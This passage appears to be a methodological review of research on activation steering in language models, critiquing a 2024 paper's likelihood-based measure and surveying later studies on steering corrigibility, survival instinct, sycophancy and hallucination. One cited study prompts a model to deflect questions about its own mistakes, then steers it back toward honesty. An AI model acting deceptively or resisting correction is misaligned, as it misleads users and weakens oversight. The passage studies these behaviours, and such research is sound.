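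If they did divide, even a small score could reflect a substantial change in behavior, because most words in a continuation do little to determine which behavior it shows. Once a reply has begun "I would rather have the car now", the explanation that follows is fairly predictable with or without steering. Suppose steering raises the probability of the one word that decides the short-term choice from 2% to 40% and leaves the rest unchanged. The log-likelihood rises by 3, and with the normalizer held at −55 the score is about 0.05. This is lower than ITI's score, even though the model now makes the short-term choice 20 times as often.

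Length also affects the sorting. Unless the continuations are of similar length, the least likely positives will tend to be the long ones and the most likely negatives the short ones. The top 25%, which is meant to contain the cases in which the model resists the behavior, may therefore partly contain cases in which GPT-4 wrote long continuations.

### Could a meaningless vector score well?

Sorting creates another problem, which even a perfect normalizer would not fix. The top of the list consists of positives with unusually low likelihoods and negatives with unusually high ones. Anything that pulls all log-likelihoods toward the middle will raise those of these positives and lower those of these negatives, and both changes count as success.

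Another invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four positive continuations have values of −30, −40, −50 and −60, and four negatives have the same values, so the normalizer is −45. An intervention unrelated to the behavior then moves every value halfway toward −45. The least likely positive rises from −60 to −52.5, the most likely negative falls from −30 to −37.5, and the normalizer stays the same. At the top 25%, the score is (7.5, 7.5) if the researchers subtract. If they divide, it is about (0.17, 0.17), which is twice what ITI achieved. Yet positives and negatives are still equally likely on average, and the model has acquired no preference for either.

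In this example, the score falls to 5 at the top 50%, 2.5 at the top 75%, and zero over the whole list. Such a decline would not prove that a vector only compresses the range, because a real steering effect might also be largest where there is most room for improvement. Averaging over all 50 continuations would be a simple safeguard, but it would bring back the cases that Pres and colleagues had good reason to leave out.

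Compression is a plausible side effect of steering. Adding a large vector to the activations can flatten a model's next-token probabilities, raising those that were very low and lowering those that were very high. How much this happens with CAA or ITI on these sentences would have to be measured.

A random-vector control would test whether compression from general disruption could explain the hallucination vector's result. The researchers would add vectors of the same length as the steering vector, but in random directions, at the same layer and tokens, then sort and average the results in the same way. If random vectors scored about 0.03 on both entries, the hallucination vector's result would be no evidence of an effect on truthfulness. If they scored zero, such compression would be an unlikely explanation. Comparison with the unsteered model cannot separate these cases. Random vectors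 can also change scores. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction alone lowered the score for social events in a model's stories.

The control matters most for ITI, because a shift toward truthful sentences might produce its two equal entries, but pure compression also produced two equal entries in the example. A fair control for ITI would apply random shifts of the same size to the same attention heads.

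### Less effective than previously reported?

The paper's evidence is weakest where its conclusion compares its results with earlier ones. The earlier figures were answer-letter probabilities, GPT-4 ratings and truthfulness scores, whereas Pres and colleagues reported changes in renormalized log-likelihood. No formula converts a two-point rise in a GPT-4 rating into an expected score on the new measure, so 0.04 can't be called higher or lower than the earlier figures implied.

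Pres et al. could have compared the new measure with an earlier one by running both on the same model, vectors, multiplier and prompts. If GPT-4 had rated the steered replies as much more corrigible while the likelihoods hardly changed, there would have been a real disagreement to explain. They could also have scored an intervention known to work, such as the system prompt in which Panickssery and colleagues told the model that it was "always willing to be corrected or changed". The corrigibility vector's score of 0.04 would look weak if that prompt scored 0.40, but respectable if it scored 0.05.

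The ranking of the behaviors gives the conclusion some indirect support, because rankings can be compared across different scales and this one differs between the two measures. In the CAA paper's free-text ratings, myopia and corrigibility showed the largest gains, while subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the hallucination rating only from 3.28 to 2.60. On the likelihood measure, subtracting the hallucination vector did best of the three and was the only one with two positive entries. Pres and colleagues also used twice the multiplier that Panickssery and colleagues had used for those ratings, so weak steering is unlikely to explain the low scores, although strong steering may make fluent text less likely in general.

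This support is limited because the differences between behaviors are small and the paper gives no error bars. Log-likelihoods don't vary from run to run, but a different dozen prompts would have given different averages. If the changes for individual continuations had a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 12 of them would have a standard error of about 0.014. The −0.01 for corrigibility would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the −0.02 for myopia nearly so. All the results also come from one model with 7 billion parameters and, for CAA, from one layer and one multiplier. A vector that does badly at one setting may do better at another, and the best setting may differ between behaviors.

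Pres and colleagues acknowledged two large limitations. One is that the measure doesn't account for the whole distribution over next tokens. It scores only the words that GPT-4 wrote, so if steering makes the model more likely to express the behavior in other words, the measure can miss the change. In their own myopia demonstration, the shift showed up in the model's alternatives for a single word.

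The other limitation is that GPT-4's sentences may be unlike anything Llama would write, in which case the test doesn't fully satisfy the paper's first property, an open-ended context. Pres et al. replied that this is "less critical" because the measure compares likelihoods before and after steering. That is a fair answer to one worry, since if GPT-4's style lowers the likelihoods equally with and without steering, its effect cancels out.

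The reply is less convincing if steering changes which style the model tends to use. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, so the model will almost never produce that exact sentence, and its likelihood matters only as a proxy for the many responses that express the same attitude. Suppose the corrigibility vector makes Llama produce "Sure, go ahead!" much more often, while GPT-4's positive continuation begins "I appreciate your guidance and welcome this modification". The measured likelihood of corrigible text could then fall even though Llama was producing more of it. Pres and colleagues could have checked for this by having Llama generate the continuations, under system prompts for and against each behavior, and seeing whether the scores stayed the same.

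## Whether multiple-choice steering carries over to free text

Pres and colleagues supported their case for free-text testing with a single question about corrigibility. Later researchers have run whole sets of prompts in both formats, and their results support the premise that a vector's gain on multiple choice poorly predicts its effect on free-text replies. But multiple choice can understate an effect as well as overstate it, and vectors built from free text often steer free-text replies well.

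### The same vectors in both formats

In the most direct test, Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Each model answered about 50 free-text prompts per behavior, unsteered and with multipliers of 2 and −2, which gave 918 replies. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) scored every reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. People also scored 180 replies without knowing which model or multiplier had produced them, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with the judges'.

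Averaged over the two models, steering raised the free-text score by 1.60 for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy, and changed it by −0.13 for refusal. Multiple choice gave a different order. There, hallucination and refusal had large and nearly equal gains, while sycophancy fell slightly. The results for each model are more revealing than the averages:

| Behavior | Model | Multiple choice | Free text (95% interval) |
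|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The multiple-choice figures are changes in the log-likelihood margin between the two answers, at a multiplier of 1, so only their signs and order can be compared with the free-text scores. On the 7B model, which Pres and colleagues also used, the order is reversed. The only vector with a clear effect on free text was the one without a multiple-choice gain, so a developer who screened these vectors by multiple choice would have rejected it and kept the two with large gains.

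The prompts may partly explain the refusal result. GPT-5.1's average refusal score did not change, with a confidence interval of zero to zero. The model may have clearly refused some requests and clearly answered the rest, whether or not it was steered. Steering might have affected refusals on more borderline requests.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar pattern with newly built CAA vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj chose a layer and multiplier for each behavior using multiple-choice questions, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks, and then fixed those settings for all later tests. The free-text test covered three of the seven behaviors, with 24 prompts each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. These are the averages over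 the four models:

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered.

In both studies, upward steering increased sycophancy in free text but did not increase refusal. But sycophancy was hard to increase in Raj's multiple-choice tests. In a separate experiment with vectors built from questions about either politics or language research, upward steering never raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer by more than 0.03. One possible reason is that a choice between two fixed answers leaves out much of what makes a reply sycophantic, such as praising the user's reasoning or failing to mention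 objections.

### Do the answer letters explain the gap?

A vector built from answer letters might partly encode the letters themselves, which would help on multiple choice but not in free text. Gao and colleagues tested this on NormBank, a dataset of judgments about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters in the test questions without changing the vectors.

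The vector mostly kept favoring C, even when another letter stood for "expected". A vector that encoded only that meaning should have favored the new letter. With the original letters, steering shifted the margin by 4.63, averaged over four models. Under the five other assignments, the shift toward the original letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift toward the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A version of ITI gave the same pattern on the three models where it worked. On a dataset of everyday actions labeled bad, ok or good, however, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

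Letter bias is a serious concern for anyone who builds vectors from questions with fixed labels, but Panickssery and colleagues had balanced their letters. Balancing helps. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letter assignments, three of the four models followed meaning more than letters, up from one. Gao and colleagues also swapped A and B in the test questions for the published CAA vectors, and the hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effect. Letter bias therefore cannot explain why the refusal vector fails to make the model write more refusals, since it steers the model toward the answer that refuses, whatever its letter.

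### Random vectors and shuffled labels

Raj ran the random-vector control that the 2024 paper lacked, along with two other controls, on multiple-choice questions at 109 combinations of model, behavior, layer and multiplier. Raj measured the change in the average probability of the intended answer on questions that were not used to build the vectors or choose the settings.

Raj compared each CAA vector with three sets of about 20 controls:

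- Random vectors had the same length as the CAA vector.
- Label-shuffled vectors came from the same questions by the same procedure, except that a coin toss decided which answer in each pair counted as showing the behavior.
- Disruption-matched vectors were also random, but Raj scaled each one until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did.

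Across all 109 settings, CAA raised the probability by 0.124 on average. The average for every type of control was close to zero. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 0.168 for CAA, 0.004 for random vectors, 0.002 for shuffled vectors and 0.014 for disruption-matched vectors.

These controls show that CAA's multiple-choice gains depend on the vector's direction, which in turn depends on which answers show the behavior. A push of the same size or an equal amount of disruption is not enough. For hallucination, corrigibility and myopia on Llama 2, Raj's procedure selected layer 13, the same layer Pres and colleagues used, so their CAA vectors are unlikely to have been meaningless. This conclusion does not extend to their likelihood scores, because sorting the continuations can reward disruption in a way that Raj's measure does not.

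The near-zero averages make the shuffled vectors look more inert than they are. A shuffled vector can point partly toward the real one or partly away from it, so the gains and losses cancel in the average. On Llama 3.1, the CAA vector beat all 20 of its shuffled controls at only 53% of the settings. For that model, a single successful vector would be weak evidence that the labels mattered.

Raj did not run the controls in free text, where they would have been especially useful. Hallucination scores rose by about 0.22 whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it. One would expect this if steering made the replies slightly worse and the judge counted the errors as hallucinations. That explanation would be likely if random vectors also raised the score by about 0.2.

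### Vectors built from free replies

The results so far are for vectors built from multiple-choice answers. Vectors built from the activations of complete replies often give much stronger results on free text.

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), Shawn Im and Yixuan Li asked whether the same way of building a steering vector works best for both multiple choice and free text. They compared four methods on seven behaviors, using Llama 2 7B Chat. In multiple choice, CAA's averaging did best on all seven. For free text, they built new vectors from questions followed by written answers, and GPT-4 rated the steered replies from 1 to 10. CAA did best on four behaviors and came second on the other three, behind a vector taken from a trained classifier, as in ITI.

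The ranking largely carried over, but the exceptions were large. On corrigibility, the gap between steering toward the behavior and steering away from it was 7.58 points for the classifier vector and 2.28 for CAA, although CAA had been ahead in multiple choice. Differences in strength might account for some of this, since Im and Li tuned the multiplier for each method in multiple choice but used 1 and −1 throughout in free text. They also proved that the average difference is the single vector that brings the negative activations closest, in mean squared distance, to their positive counterparts. As the corrigibility result illustrates, the closest match in activations need not produce the strongest change in behavior.

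Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found that it matters a great deal which tokens supply the activations. They used system prompts to make a model write replies that did and did not show a behavior, and built vectors from 128 such pairs. One version averaged the activations over the whole reply, and another used only the last token. They chose the layer and multiplier on 32 prompts and tested on 32 others, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best layer gave these changes:

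| Behavior | Average over the reply | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | 0.30 → 0.85 | 0.39 → 0.65 |
| Corrigibility | 0.72 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 0.95 |
| Hallucination | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.25 → 0.39 |
| Survival instinct | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.25 → 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.39 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.69 |

Hallucination could look almost perfectly steerable or barely steerable on the same model, depending on how the steering vector was built. A poor free-text result for a vector built from answer letters is therefore much stronger evidence against that vector than against steering the behavior at all. The 2024 paper's CAA results cover only vectors built from answer letters.

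The strongest case for steering in free text comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to behave badly, then tried to undo the effect by steering. In 112 honesty scenarios, the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the system prompt told it to deflect questions about what it had done. In 40 other scenarios, users described emotional difficulties, and the system prompt told the model to be dismissive. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the responses for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100, and scored coherence separately.

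The researchers compared ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two selective methods that act only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. One moves those activations to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary. The table gives the trait score followed by the coherence score:

| Condition | Honesty / coherence | Compassion / coherence |
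|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, unsteered | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 |
| Hostile system prompt, unsteered | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 |
| Hostile, same vector everywhere | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 |
| Hostile, moved to target | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 |
| Hostile, reflected | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 |

The best methods recovered about three-quarters of the lost honesty and nearly all of the lost compassion, with at most a modest loss of coherence. The honesty vector also worked outside these scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, the two selective methods raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%.

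These results depend heavily on where the steering is applied. For the results in the table, the researchers steered every token, including those of the hostile system prompt, so the vector could change how the model processed its instructions. When they steered only the reply, as CAA does, honesty reached 38 to 42 and compassion reached 62. Both scores improved on the hostile baseline, but honesty was still far from restored.

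### When broken text fools the judge

A judge has to score whether steering worked in free text, and Hundia and colleagues found no reliable substitute. The position of an answer's activation along the steering direction showed almost perfectly whether steering had worked in multiple choice, at least for three of their five behaviors, but the same check gave inconsistent results in free text across behaviors and models.

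A judge can mis-score replies when a large multiplier makes the text incoherent. It is usually told to rate how strongly a reply shows one behavior, and its instructions may not cover replies that make no sense. Hundia and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores nonsense as hallucination, an understandable mistake since garbled text often contains false or unsupported statements. A researcher who saw only the score would conclude that the vector had made the model hallucinate, when it had made the model incoherent.

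The opposite error can also occur, where a vector that merely confuses the model appears to suppress corrigibility. On a scale from 0 to 10, an off-topic reply may get the same low corrigibility score as one that firmly resists correction. To separate these cases, Hundia and colleagues used a scale from −5 to 5 for behaviors with a real opposite, with neutral replies in the middle. They also had the judge score fluency from 0 to 2, and kept a combination of layer and multiplier only if at least 29 of 32 replies scored 1 or more.

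Raj's experiment shows how much damage multiple-choice tests can miss. Llama 3.1 failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts before judging, so the scores for those conditions cover only finished replies. The same settings also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that require written working, by about 10 percentage points on average, even though Raj had chosen them to keep losses on the three benchmarks within 3 points.

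Likelihoods can be used to check replies without a judge. Herbster and colleagues measured the probability that the unsteered model, given the good system prompt, assigned to the first 50 tokens of the steered model's replies. This reverses the procedure of Pres and colleagues and avoids its problem with GPT-4's phrasing, because it scores text that the steered model produces. It can reveal broken text, which would be very improbable under the unsteered model, but it can't replace a behavior score, since a fluent lie may be quite probable.

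### How later researchers cite the paper

Some later accounts of the 2024 paper are accurate. The *Sober Look* post follows the paper's findings closely, and Gao and colleagues paraphrase its four properties fairly.

Herbster and colleagues credit Pres and colleagues with a finding that isn't in their paper. They note that nearly all steering tests are single-turn (one user message and one reply) and write that Pres and colleagues showed such tests to "systematically overestimate steering effectiveness". Pres and colleagues' paper contains no conversation longer than one turn, so it could not have shown this. It compared multiple choice with free text, using a single turn in each. It also didn't find a systematic error in one direction, since the printed reply in its myopia example understated the effect of steering. Herbster and colleagues' own results don't show the overestimate either.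 All three of their methods kept the trait restored in conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, although adding the same vector everywhere made the model repeat itself more.

Bas and Novak also attribute to the paper properties that are not among its four.

The paper's conclusion is worded more strongly than its abstract and introduction, which may have led readers to overstate the finding. In the abstract, Pres and colleagues limit the finding to "some interventions", and in the introduction they write that reported success "may be overstated". In the conclusion, they say they have "demonstrated" that "interventions, such as Contrastive Activation Addition, perform worse than previously reported". Read alone, that sentence makes a broader claim than the data support.
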